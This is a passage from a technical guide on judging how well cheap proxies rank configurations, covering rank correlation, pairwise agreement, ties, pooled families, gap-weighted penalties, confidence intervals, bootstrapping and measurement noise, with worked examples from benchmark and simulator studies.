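A single extreme case distorts Pearson correlation much more than ρ, since in a ranking it counts only as first or last. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) found that every automatic machine translation score had a Pearson correlation above 0.97 with human judgments when a sample of ten systems included the most extreme English–German system. For English–Kazakh, removing outliers lowered the correlation for the BLEU score from 0.85 to 0.58. But removing outliers can also hide a real failure, as it does for Gujarati–English, where most of the automatic scores rated an outlier too highly.

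A fair comparison of correlations between two groups needs a similar range of values in both. *MIRAGE* (Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay, 2026) tests whether models that predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins do better on well-studied protein families. Binding strengths vary more in those families, which alone would raise the correlation, so the paper calculates each Pearson correlation over the same window of binding strengths. For one model, the correlation was still about 0.45 higher in the best-studied families than in families with a single known structure, so the wider range doesn't explain the difference.

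### Pooling several families

When a test mixes families of configurations, ρ can be high because the proxy orders the families correctly, even if it reverses the order within each one. ρ can also be low when the proxy orders configurations correctly within each family but misorders the families. In this example, each family is one model with three token budgets.

| Family | Estimates (s) | Measurements, case 1 (s) | Measurements, case 2 (s) |
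|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 5, 6, 7 | 9, 8, 7 | 61, 62, 63 |
| Medium model | 15, 16, 17 | 25, 24, 23 | 23, 24, 25 |
| Large model | 40, 41, 42 | 63, 62, 61 | 7, 8, 9 |
| **ρ within each family** | | −1 | 1 |
| **ρ over all nine** | | 0.8 | −0.8 |

In case 1, the pooled ρ of 0.8 would mislead a developer who has already chosen a model and wants to choose its token budget, because relying on the proxy would always lead to the slowest budget. In case 2, the proxy is perfect for choosing the budget but useless for choosing the model. This could happen if the small model ran on slow hardware that the proxy did not account for.

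*A Unified Theory of Scale* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two parts:

*pooled correlation = η₁η₂B + √((1 − η₁²)(1 − η₂²)) × W*

Here *B* is the correlation between family averages, and *W* is the correlation left after subtracting each family's average from its members. *η₁²* and *η₂²* are the shares of the variation in estimates and in measurements that lie between families. The formula is for Pearson correlation, so applying it to ranks gives ρ. In the example, 90% of the variation in ranks lies between families, so the pooled value in case 1 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The order within families affects the pooled value less when the families differ more.

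*Auditing Metrics for Synthetic Data Utility* (Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations between and within families of datasets for proxies that predict whether artificial images will make good training data. It covers 21 datasets from seven families. One proxy, based on a program called LoFTR that matches points between real and artificial images, had a pooled Pearson correlation of 0.529 with the performance of the trained models. The correlation was 0.677 between family averages but only 0.235 within families. The within-family correlation is more relevant for choosing between versions of a dataset, because the training and testing procedure stayed the same only within a family, but it is uncertain because it rests on 20 datasets. The pooled correlation can also depend heavily on one family. For a closely related version of the LoFTR proxy, it fell from 0.545 to 0.160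 without a family of images of industrial metal objects.

The mix of model families can even change the sign of ρ. *BenchScope* (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. ρ was −0.635 among 188 models but about +0.5 among all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard. *BenchScope* attributes the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes. The 95% interval for the smaller set, −0.714 to −0.540, was entirely negative. Such an interval accounts for random variation in drawing models from one mix, but not for how ρ would change with a different mix.

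Calculating ρ separately for each family avoids the problem but leaves few configurations for each calculation. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which compares a language model's ratings of Russian-language answers with those of experts, describes both difficulties. Pooling all rating criteria can raise ρ just because some criteria get higher scores from all raters, but the samples for a single criterion were so small that chance affected the ranks. The paper chose an intermediate grouping and calculated one ρ for each combination of rated model and task type.

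### What to state beside ρ

A report of ρ should state which configurations the developer included and left out, how widely their measured values are spread, and how the developer chose them. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which offers small versions of document-search tests, does the first of these well. For each comparison with a full-size test, it gives the number of models (18 to 24) and excludes any model without results on every task. It also states how it ranks ties and lists each model's ranks and scores, so readers can recalculate ρ or check it over a narrower range.

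The spread affects how to interpret Li and colleagues' results. The two configurations they single out on GSM8K, one chosen for speed and one for accuracy, take 10.9 and 88.3 seconds. Ranking configurations is much easier over an eightfold range than when they are a few seconds apart, so the latency ρ of 0.98 is weak evidence that the proxy can rank configurations with similar latencies. However, a narrow range does not seem to explain the weaker accuracy result on MATH-500, because the corresponding two configurations there differ by ten percentage points in accuracy, compared with four on GSM8K, where ρ was higher.

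The sampling method affects ρ even when the range is fixed, because configurations spaced evenly from fastest to slowest include few close pairs, while a random draw may include many. Li and colleagues say only that they sampled the 20 configurations from the compiled set, which is the estimated frontier. Sampling from the frontier limits what the accuracy ρ can show. Slower configurations on the estimated frontier always have higher estimated accuracy, so ranking the 20 by estimated accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by estimated latency, apart from ties. A developer would therefore get the same accuracy ρ of 0.93 on GSM8K by assuming that slower configurations are more accurate. This result can't show whether the proxy can identify a slow, inaccurate configuration, because the estimated frontier contains none that the proxy rates that way. Testing this requires measurements of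 configurations off the estimated frontier, which Li and colleagues made in a separate experiment on two of the benchmarks.

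## Pairwise agreement and the size of the difference

Besides ρ, Li and colleagues report pairwise agreement, the share of configuration pairs that the proxy and the target measurement put in the same order. A pair counts as a match if the configuration with the better proxy estimate also has the better target measurement. *N* configurations form *N(N − 1)/2* pairs.

The six latency configurations from the previous section form 15 pairs. The proxy puts only one pair, L2 and L3, in the wrong order, so its agreement is 14/15, or 0.933.

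Kendall's τ (tau) uses the same count. It is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, here 14/15 − 1/15 = 0.867. When there are no ties, the two shares add up to 1, which gives

*agreement = (τ + 1)/2*

A proxy that ranks at random gets about half of all pairs right, so its agreement is about 0.5, while its τ is about 0. Agreement can therefore look better than it is to readers who expect random ranking to score 0. An agreement of 0.8 corresponds to a τ of 0.6, which is 60% of the way from random to perfect ranking.

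Pairwise agreement penalizes large displacements less than ρ does, because it counts each reversed pair once, while ρ squares the number of places each configuration moves. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours among six configurations gives an agreement of 0.8 and a ρ of 0.829. Moving the fastest configuration to last place reverses five pairs, which gives an agreement of 0.667 but a ρ of only 0.143.

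A developer can also compute agreement separately for different kinds of pairs. In the earlier example of three model families with three token budgets each, the proxy ordered the families correctly but reversed the order within each one. Its agreement over all 36 pairs is 0.75, which looks tolerable, but it is 1 for the 27 pairs from different families and 0 for the nine pairs within a family.

### Ties

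How ties are counted can greatly change the result. For example, the coarse proxy that labels L1, L2 and L3 "fast" and the other three "slow" orders the nine fast–slow pairs correctly and leaves the other six pairs tied.

| Rule for pairs that only the proxy ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Count them as mistakes | 9/15 = 0.6 |
| Count them as half right | 12/15 = 0.8 |
| Leave them out | 9/9 = 1 |

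Li and colleagues use the first rule. Their formula compares the signs of the estimated and measured differences, so a difference of zero matches only another zero. The second rule corresponds to a developer picking at random between tied configurations, and it preserves the identity with τ if the denominator of τ still counts all 15 pairs. Leaving ties out is risky because a proxy that separates hardly any configurations can then score perfectly.

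Under the first rule, a proxy that ties L2 and L3 has the same agreement (14/15) as one that reverses them, although the tie gives a higher ρ.

Ties in the target measurement can also lower pairwise agreement. On MATH-500, the two configurations that Li and colleagues single out differ by about 40 correct answers on a test of about 400 problems. If 20 configurations were scattered evenly over that range, four or five of their 190 pairs would have identical accuracy by chance. Each tie would lower the agreement by about half a percentage point unless the proxy tied the same pair.

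### FlowCompile's ordering test

Li and colleagues tested 20 configurations per benchmark and found that agreement averaged 0.95 for latency and 0.90 for accuracy. Agreement was lowest for accuracy on MATH-500, at 0.81, which means the proxy put about 36 of the 190 pairs in the wrong order. Accuracy agreement on GSM8K was 0.89, so the overall average implies about 0.95 for the other two benchmarks.

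Readers may take a high ρ and a high agreement as two separate confirmations. To see how far one follows from the other, suppose that estimates and measurements have a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. Their Pearson correlation *r* then determines both figures, so ρ is enough to calculate the agreement:

*r = 2 sin(πρ/6)*

*agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π*

For a ρ of 0.81, *r* is 0.823, its arcsine is 0.967, and the agreement is 0.5 + 0.967/π, or 0.81. The same calculation for the other published values gives the last column below.

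| Estimate | ρ | Reported agreement | Agreement implied by ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latency, GSM8K | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Latency, MATH-500 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Latency, HotpotQA | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Latency, LiveCodeBench | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, GSM8K | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy, MATH-500 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The reported agreement figures match those implied by ρ for accuracy and are two or three hundredths higher for latency, partly because the formula assumes a very large number of configurations and gives slightly low values for 20. Agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond ρ, as expected, since both summarize the same two rankings. It also shares ρ's weakness that all 20 configurations come from the estimated frontier.

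Pairwise agreement is easier to interpret than ρ, since a developer can understand "36 wrong pairs out of 190" without knowing a formula. But it doesn't measure how much the configurations in each wrong pair differ, which could be a tenth of a percentage point or five points.

### Agreement at each size of gap

Like ρ, average agreement over all pairs depends on how many configurations are close together. Suppose a proxy orders 60% of close pairs and 98% of distant pairs correctly. If 20% of the pairs are close, its agreement is 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.90. If 70% are close, its agreement falls to 0.71.

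It is more informative to report agreement as a function of the gap, the difference between two configurations on the target measurement. In a simple model, each estimate contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the proxy has no other error. It then orders a pair with gap *d* correctly with probability

*Φ(d / (σ√2))*

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With a σ of two percentage points, the probability is 64% for a gap of one point, 76% for two points and 92% for four. It reaches 80% at a gap of about 2.4 points.

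In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta measured such curves for small subsets of benchmark questions, using published results from up to 470 language models. In a typical trial, they used the results of 300 models to choose a subset, then compared 50 other models, which form 1,225 pairs, on both the subset and the larger pool it came from. They grouped the pairs by their gap on the larger pool, in steps of half a percentage point, and calculated the share of each group that the subset ordered correctly. They repeated this 50 times with different random divisions of models and questions.

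They summarize each curve with a single number, the minimum detectable ability difference, which is the smallest gap at which the subset orders at least 80% of pairs correctly. The 80% threshold follows the conventions of statistical power analysis. Varying it between 70% and 95% changed the values but not the general pattern.

The results depend strongly on the number of questions. The table covers MMLU-Pro, the similar benchmark MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

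| Questions in subset | Models and benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All sizes, MMLU-Pro | No method reaches 80% for gaps below 3.5 points; for two-point gaps, none exceeds 65% |
| 25 | 32 models with 8 billion parameters, MMLU-Pro | No method reaches 80% for gaps below 5 points |
| 250 | All sizes, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard | All methods reach 80% at gaps of 2 points or less |
| 500 | All sizes, MMLU-Pro | Several methods, including random choice, exceed 90% for two-point gaps |

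The result for 25 questions matters most to a developer choosing between similar candidates. Most of the 32 models scored between 27% and 40% on the full benchmark, and 51% of the pairs were no more than five points apart. The paper describes these comparisons as "not likely to be preserved", which is too strong, because a subset that orders such pairs correctly less than 80% of the time can still be right well over half the time. Adding questions helps only gradually, and even with 1,000, 21% of the pairs were within the two-point gap that most methods needed.

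The threshold was at most five points with 100 questions chosen subject by subject and a fresh set of questions as the reference. A third of the pairs among models with 6 to 8 billion parameters were closer than that, as were 36% of the pairs among models with about 70 billion, but only 7% of the pairs that matched a small model with a large one. A test that mixes both sizes can therefore show high agreement even if the proxy is unreliable for comparing models within either size.

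Kendall's τ does not show these differences. Anchor Points groups questions on which models tend to do well or badly together and keeps one question per group. With ten questions, it had a τ of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These correspond to pairwise agreements of about 0.87 and 0.72. Yet the smallest detectable gap was six points on both. τ was probably higher on BIG-Bench Hard because the models' scores ranged from 25% to 75% there but only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so many more pairs were easy to order.

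Conversely, with ten questions from MMLU-Pro, random choice and a method called tinyBenchmarks had the same τ, but random choice needed a much larger gap to order pairs reliably.

Some of Anchor Points' advantage on very small subsets may come from ties. Yauney and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the better model scores strictly higher on the subset. A ten-question test has only 11 possible scores. Two models that each answer 35% of questions correctly would tie on it almost one time in five if their results were independent. Anchor Points rarely produces ties because it averages the probabilities that a model assigns to the right answers instead of counting right answers. Its advantage shrinks as the subset grows. With 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, the detectable gap was 4.1 points for Anchor Points and 6.6 for random choice. With 100 questions, the gaps were 3.7 and 4.4. At around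 250 questions, random choice was competitive with the more elaborate methods.

With 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, Anchor Points estimated the models' scores with a higher average error than random selection did, but it could order pairs of models whose scores were closer together.

The curve shows how reliable a comparison is for a known gap on the target measurement, but a developer choosing between unmeasured configurations knows only the gap between their estimates. The developer can also group pairs by estimated gap, using configurations that have both estimates and measurements. The resulting curve applies directly to new choices. For example, it can show how often a configuration with a three-point lead in the estimates also leads on the target measurement. Either curve needs many pairs in each group, so Li and colleagues' 190 pairs per benchmark would allow only a few wide groups.

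### Agreement in two larger tests

Pairwise agreement is especially suited to choosing training data, because developers often compare one candidate dataset with another. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained language models on 25 text collections to test whether results from small models can predict which collection is best for a large one. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, which change a model's starting values and the order of its training data. The target measurement was the billion-parameter models' accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, averaged over the benchmarks and the three seeds.

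Ranking the collections by the results of models with 150 million parameters ordered about 80% of pairs correctly. The 25 collections form 300 pairs, so about 60 were in the wrong order. Because the amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, a small model needed roughly 2% of the computation of a large one. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computation.

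The average covers very different comparisons, because several of the collections are versions of one source with different filters and others come from different sources. A developer making small adjustments to a filter will probably face smaller gaps than the average pair in this test, and should expect agreement below 80%.

How well small models predicted the order also depended on the benchmark. They predicted it well on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the order was hardly predictable until the computing power approached that of the full-size runs. Magnusson and colleagues explain such differences by noise, the variation between runs that differ only in their seed, and spread, the variation between the average results of different collections. A comparison is reliable when the spread is large relative to the noise, the same principle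 as *d/σ* in the formula above. MMLU was predictable mainly because its noise was low, and ARC Easy because its spread was wide.

Changing how the proxy is scored can improve this ratio without additional training. Small models solve almost none of the problems in the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, so their accuracies hardly differ, and agreement with the accuracy ranking of the large models was close to chance. Scoring the small models by the probability they assign to the correct solution raised agreement to about 80%. The same change did not help on two mathematics benchmarks.

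*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicts results on expensive agent benchmarks from cheap questions that don't involve an agent. It uses results for 14 models on four agent benchmarks: GAIA, which requires web research; two versions of SWE-Bench, which require fixing software; and SWT-Bench, which requires writing tests that expose bugs. The cheap questions came from 19 other benchmarks, covering skills such as planning, coding and following instructions.

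For each agent benchmark, PACE selects 100 questions in two ways. It chooses some because success on them correlates most strongly with the agent scores. It chooses the rest by multiplying this correlation by a measure of how much a question contributes to the overall pattern of differences between models. One regression then predicts agent scores from the answers, and a second predicts which of two models is better. Song and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one model at a time, selecting the questions and fitting the regressions with the other 13, and making predictions for the model left out.

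| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | ρ | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

The proxy's errors were smallest on SWE-Bench Verified, yet it ordered the models least accurately there. This is most likely because the 14 models had similar scores, so even an error of two points could reverse many pairs. On SWT-Bench, errors more than twice as large affected the ordering much less.

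These figures come from only 14 models, which form 91 pairs, so an agreement of 84% leaves about 14 pairs in the wrong order. The design also makes the comparisons somewhat easier than they will be in use. Every tested pair consists of the model left out and one of the 13 others, whose real agent scores the regression had already used. The agreement therefore describes how well PACE places one new model among known ones. If both models were new, both scores would be uncertain, and agreement would probably be lower, even if both models resembled the 14 in the study.

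### Weighting mistakes by the gap

Robotics researchers have a measure that directly includes the size of the gap between two models. They often test robot-control models in a simulator because trials on real robots are slow, and they need to know whether the simulator ranks the models correctly. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, object that Spearman correlation ignores how far apart two models are when the simulator puts them in the wrong order. A small gap in the real results may be due to chance, so a simulator's failure to reproduce it is weak evidence against the simulator.

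Their alternative is the mean maximum rank violation. For each configuration *i*, it takes all the configurations *j* that the proxy puts on the wrong side of *i* and finds the largest gap among them. It then averages these largest gaps over all *N* configurations:

*MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |tᵢ − tⱼ| × [the proxy orders i and j wrongly]*

Here *tᵢ* is the target measurement of configuration *i*, and the bracket equals 1 if the order is wrong and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gives 0.

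In the six-configuration example, the proxy reverses L2 and L3, which take 13 and 11 seconds. The largest wrongly ordered gap is two seconds for each of these and zero for the other four, so the average is (2 + 2)/6 = 0.67 seconds. If L2 took 21 seconds, the average would rise to (10 + 10)/6 = 3.33 seconds, but ρ and pairwise agreement would stay the same.

The measure remains in use. *SimFoundry* (2026), which describes a tool that generates simulated scenes for training and testing robots, reports it together with Pearson correlation. It is also the penalty that *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* uses in its comparison of simulators. Two results from that comparison show what the measure adds:

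| Simulator and test | ρ | Pairwise agreement | Mean maximum rank violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, changed lighting and image quality | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.102 |
| REALM, unfamiliar objects | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.023 |

The agreement figures follow from the published rankings of the five robot-control models. Both simulators ranked one model two places too high, which reversed two of the ten pairs. The rankings and penalties together also limit how large the real gaps in those pairs can have been. The larger gap was at least 17 percentage points of real success rate in the SIMPLER test, but less than six in the REALM test. A developer who relied on SIMPLER to choose between the two models with the larger gap could therefore have lost about three times as much real success rate as one who did the same with REALM, or more. The success rates are uncertain because each combination of model, task and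 type of change had only five real trials.

The measure also has drawbacks. It is in the units of the target measurement, so a value in seconds can't be compared with one in percentage points. Even two values in seconds are hard to compare if one set of configurations is much more spread out. As a rough reference point, a completely reversed ranking of evenly spaced configurations gives a value of about three quarters of the range from best to worst.

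Adding configurations that are easy to rank also lowers this measure, just as it raises ρ and agreement. Adding four slower configurations in the correct order to the six-configuration example reduces the measure from 0.67 to 0.4 seconds, although the proxy still reverses L2 and L3. The measure also takes only the largest gap for each configuration, so a configuration that the proxy reverses with a distant rival contributes the same amount whether or not the proxy also reverses it with several closer ones.

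## How many configurations and how much measurement a test needs

A ρ or an agreement calculated from 20 configurations is an estimate, because another 20 would have given a somewhat different value. The target measurements also contain random error, called reference noise, because, for example, a test has a limited number of questions or a machine runs faster on some days than on others. Testing more configurations makes the estimate steadier, but reference noise still lowers ρ and agreement on average.

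### A confidence interval for ρ

The standard interval for a correlation uses the Fisher transformation. Because ρ can't exceed 1, an estimate near 1 has more room to err downward than upward. The transformation stretches the scale near the ends so that the errors become roughly symmetric:

*z = ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))*

The 95% interval is *z* ± 1.96σ, and the developer converts each endpoint back to a correlation with *ρ = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1)*. For Pearson correlation, σ² is 1/(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of configurations. The variance is larger for rank correlation, and Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, compare an older adjustment, 1.06/(*n* − 3), with their own, (1 + ρ²/2)/(*n* − 3).

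For the accuracy estimates on MATH-500, where Li and colleagues report a ρ of 0.81 from 20 configurations, the older adjustment works out as follows:

1. *z* = ½ ln(1.81/0.19) = 1.127.
2. σ = √(1.06/17) = 0.250, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.250 = 0.489.
3. The interval for *z* runs from 0.638 to 1.616.
4. Converted back, the interval for ρ runs from 0.56 to 0.92.

Bonett and Wright's adjustment gives an interval of 0.52 to 0.93. In their simulations with 20 observations and a true ρ of 0.8, the older interval contained the true value 93.8% of the time and theirs 95.8%. When the true ρ was 0.95, coverage fell to 89.5% for the older interval and 94.0% for theirs. Their interval is therefore safer for the high correlations that developers usually report for proxies.

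Intervals this wide make many comparisons uncertain. The accuracy ρ was 0.93 on GSM8K and 0.81 on the other benchmark, but the GSM8K interval runs from 0.80 to 0.98. If the proxy were equally good on both benchmarks, a gap this large would still arise by chance almost one time in five. For the simulator comparison with five robot-control models, a ρ of 0.7 has an interval from about −0.6 to 0.98, which covers most of the possible range.

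Bonett and Wright also calculated how many observations an interval of a given total width requires. These are their figures for 95% intervals:

| Expected ρ | Width 0.3 | Width 0.2 | Width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 60 | 129 | 503 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 72 | 269 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 27 | 86 |

Both adjustments assume that estimates and measurements have a joint normal distribution, perhaps after a monotone distortion. Pohle, Wermuth and Weiß (2025), in *Asymptotic Inference for Rank Correlations*, note that earlier work found such approximations inaccurate. They derive variance estimates that don't need this assumption and can handle ties, and provide them in an R package. But their theory is for large samples, so it doesn't guarantee accurate estimates with 20 configurations. No formula corrects for how the developer chose the configurations, either. The interval for MATH-500 applies to other samples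 from the same estimated frontier, not to configurations in general.

### Why 190 pairs are not 190 observations

Twenty configurations form 190 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each configuration appears in 19 of them. Agreement therefore has less of a data advantage over ρ than the pair count suggests. If the pairs were independent, an agreement of 0.81 would have a standard error of √(0.81 × 0.19/190), or 0.028, and a 95% interval from 0.75 to 0.87.

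The pairs are not independent, because each configuration appears in 19 of them. If the proxy badly overestimates one configuration, it can get many of those 19 pairs wrong. A better interval can be calculated from Kendall's τ, for which Bonett and Wright give a variance of 0.437/(*n* − 4) on the transformed scale. An agreement of 0.81 corresponds to a τ of 0.62. The interval for τ is 0.38 to 0.78, which gives an interval for agreement of 0.69 to 0.89. This is about as wide as the interval from 60 independent pairs would be.

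A bootstrap can replace these formulas. It imitates drawing new data by repeatedly sampling from the existing data with replacement. To respect the structure of the test, the developer resamples whole configurations, never pairs, and also resamples the test questions if their individual results are available:

1. Draw 20 configurations with replacement from the original 20.
2. Draw as many questions as the test contains, also with replacement, and use the same draw for every configuration.
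3. Recalculate each configuration's accuracy on the drawn questions, then ρ and agreement.
4. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Each draw contains, on average, about 13 of the original 20 configurations, some several times. The agreement calculation should leave out pairs made of two copies of the same configuration, because they match automatically and would raise agreement by about 0.01.

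Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested what happens when a bootstrap resamples only configurations or only test items. The configurations were 16 to 58 summarization programs, the test items were 48 to 100 source texts, and the proxy was an automatic score used in place of human ratings. They randomly split both programs and texts in half, calculated a 95% interval for the Pearson correlation from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation in the other half. They did this 1,000 times for each of three datasets.

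| What the bootstrap resampled | How often the interval contained the other half's correlation |
|---|---|
| Texts only | 58–70% |
| Programs only | 76–81% |
| Both | 82–98% |

The paper's ideal of 95% is too strict. A 95% interval should contain the true correlation 95% of the time, but the other half gives only an equally noisy estimate of it, which an accurate interval would contain about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling only texts gives intervals that are much too narrow, resampling only programs comes close, and resampling both gives intervals that are too wide. A developer with no results for individual questions can therefore get a useful interval by resampling only configurations.

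The intervals from resampling both were often very wide. On one dataset with 16 programs, the interval for ROUGE-2, the version of ROUGE that counts word pairs, implied that the metric ordered between 9% and 54% of pairs of programs wrongly.

A bootstrap should resample related questions together. If four questions share one passage, a configuration that misreads the passage may fail all four, so they contain less information than four unrelated questions. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) warns that ignoring such links makes intervals too narrow and recommends resampling by the shared condition, here the passage. Families of configurations should also be resampled whole if the developer plans to use the proxy on new families. By contrast, the intervals in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* come from redividing one collection of models and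 questions, so they don't show how much the results would change with a new collection.

### Noise in a measured accuracy

If a configuration answers a share *p* of questions correctly, its measured accuracy on a test of *M* questions has a standard error of

*√(p(1 − p)/M)*

For an accuracy of 90% on 400 questions, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

Suppose two configurations near 90% truly differ by one point. If each answers a different set of 400 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.5 points and their difference has a standard error of 1.5 × √2, or 2.1 points. The better configuration then scores higher only 68% of the time (counting a tie as half right). If both answer the same 400 questions, much of the error cancels, because a set of unusually hard questions lowers both scores.

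Only questions on which exactly one of the two configurations succeeds affect a paired comparison. For a small gap, the standard error of the difference is approximately the square root of the number of such questions, divided by *M*, the total number of questions.

| Comparison on 400 questions | Expected questions with different results | Standard error of the difference | Chance of correct order |
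|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | – | 2.1 points | 68% |
| Same questions, typical pair | 36 | 1.5 points | 75% |
| Same questions, very similar pair | 12 | 0.9 points | 88% |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that, across more than 100,000 pairs of language models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single model's accuracy. By this rule of thumb, a typical pair one point apart would need about 2,400 questions, even with pairing, to have a 95% chance of being ranked in the correct order.

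Wang divides the error into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which arises because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. If each configuration answers every question *K* times, the variance of its average score is

*(data variance + prediction variance/K)/M*

Repeating the test therefore reduces only prediction noise. This can still help a lot, because prediction noise was larger than data noise in most of Wang's paired comparisons. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging over repeated answers together reduce it to between 2 and 4. The benefit of averaging depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how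 random the answers are. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about programs, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8, but data noise was larger at 0.2.

Data noise matters only if the developer wants to draw conclusions beyond the questions on the test, which is almost always the case. It is easy to overlook because rerunning the same test doesn't reveal it.

### Smaller tests and the choice of questions

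The choice of questions matters more when a test is shorter. El Kady, Narayanan and colleagues examined this in *Stress-Testing Efficient Responsible-AI Evaluation* (August 2026), using three models that process text and images. They took about 2,000 questions each from BBQ, a test for social stereotypes, and its image-based version, BBQ-V. For each benchmark, they made five subsets with half of the questions and five with about an eighth. They compared accuracy, the share of answers with biased reasoning, and the quality of the reasoning.

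In all 18 comparisons (these three measures for three models on two benchmarks), the results varied more between the smallest subsets than between the half-size ones. For example, the standard deviation of accuracy for Qwen3-VL on BBQ-V rose from 0.8 to 2.9 points. Some increase is expected, because sampling theory predicts a rise of about 2.6 times for independent random subsets of these sizes.

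El Kady and colleagues caution that the subsets overlap, so the standard deviations describe only these subsets and are not proper margins of error. A small deviation can also mislead, because small subsets can agree closely with each other and still give the wrong gap between two models. Gemma scored 91.8% on the full BBQ set and averaged 94.1% on the five smallest subsets. The standard deviation between those subsets was only 0.4 points, though their average was 2.3 points too high. Qwen2.5 rose by only 0.3 points on the same subsets, so Gemma's lead grew from 2.9 to 4.9 points.

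### The highest agreement a perfect proxy can reach

Noise in the reference measurements limits agreement even for a proxy that gives every configuration's true accuracy. In the typical paired comparison above, such a proxy would agree with the measurements on only 75% of pairs that are one point apart. The other 25% would count as proxy errors, even though the measurements are wrong.

The limit for a whole set depends on its reliability, the share of the variation in measured values that reflects real differences:

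*R = s²/(s² + e²)*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the true values and *e* is the noise in each measurement. With pairing, *e* counts only the noise that doesn't cancel between configurations. For the typical pair on 400 questions, *e* is 1.5/√2, or 1.06 points. A perfect proxy has an expected Pearson correlation of √*R* with the measurements. If the true values and noise are normally distributed, the earlier formula for agreement, with *r* = √*R*, gives the last column below.

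| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Reliability | Highest expected ρ | Highest expected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 1.5 points | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 points | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 5 points | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

A proxy can exceed these limits by luck or because it shares errors with the target measurement, for example when both use some of the same questions.

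The MATH-500 test also has about 400 questions, so the third row of the table would roughly apply if its 20 configurations were spread evenly over a ten-point range, with accuracies near 90%. Even a perfect proxy would then typically reach an agreement of only 0.89, so an agreement of 0.81 should be compared with 0.89 rather than 1. A developer who set a pass mark of 0.9 for such a test would reject most perfect proxies.

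### Correcting for attenuation

Because noise lowers a correlation by a predictable factor, a developer can try to reverse the effect. Charles Spearman, after whom ρ is named, proposed the correction for attenuation in 1904:

*corrected correlation = observed correlation / √R*

The full version also divides by the square root of the proxy's reliability. That would be a mistake when testing a proxy, because the developer will use the proxy with its noise included.

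To estimate *R*, the developer can split the test questions randomly in half and correlate the configurations' accuracies on the two halves. If this correlation is *h*, the reliability of the full test is *2h/(1 + h)*. For example, an *h* of 0.8 gives a reliability of 0.89. Dividing by √0.89 would raise an observed correlation of 0.75 to 0.80.

At low reliability, the corrected correlation can vary widely. With a reliability of 0.47, the same 0.75 would become 1.09, which is impossible for a correlation. An observed correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.65 if the reliability is 0.6, but 0.91 if it is 0.3, and 20 configurations can't reliably distinguish those two cases. The correction also increases the margin of error by the same factor as the correlation. It assumes that the errors of the proxy and the target measurement are unrelated. If they share errors, the observed correlation is already too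 high, and the correction raises it further.

The formula is exact only for Pearson correlation, but under the normal model a developer can convert ρ to Pearson correlation, correct it and convert it back. With a reliability of 0.89, the ρ of 0.81 on MATH-500 would rise to about 0.86, a small change compared with its interval of 0.56 to 0.92. Reports should also give the uncorrected value. When reliability is low, it is better to measure again than to correct.

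### Repeated latency measurements

Latency varies between runs of the same configuration on the same questions. Suppose two configurations average 10.0 and 10.3 seconds, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds across runs. Comparing one run of each gives the correct order 66% of the time, and comparing the averages of ten runs each gives it 91% of the time.

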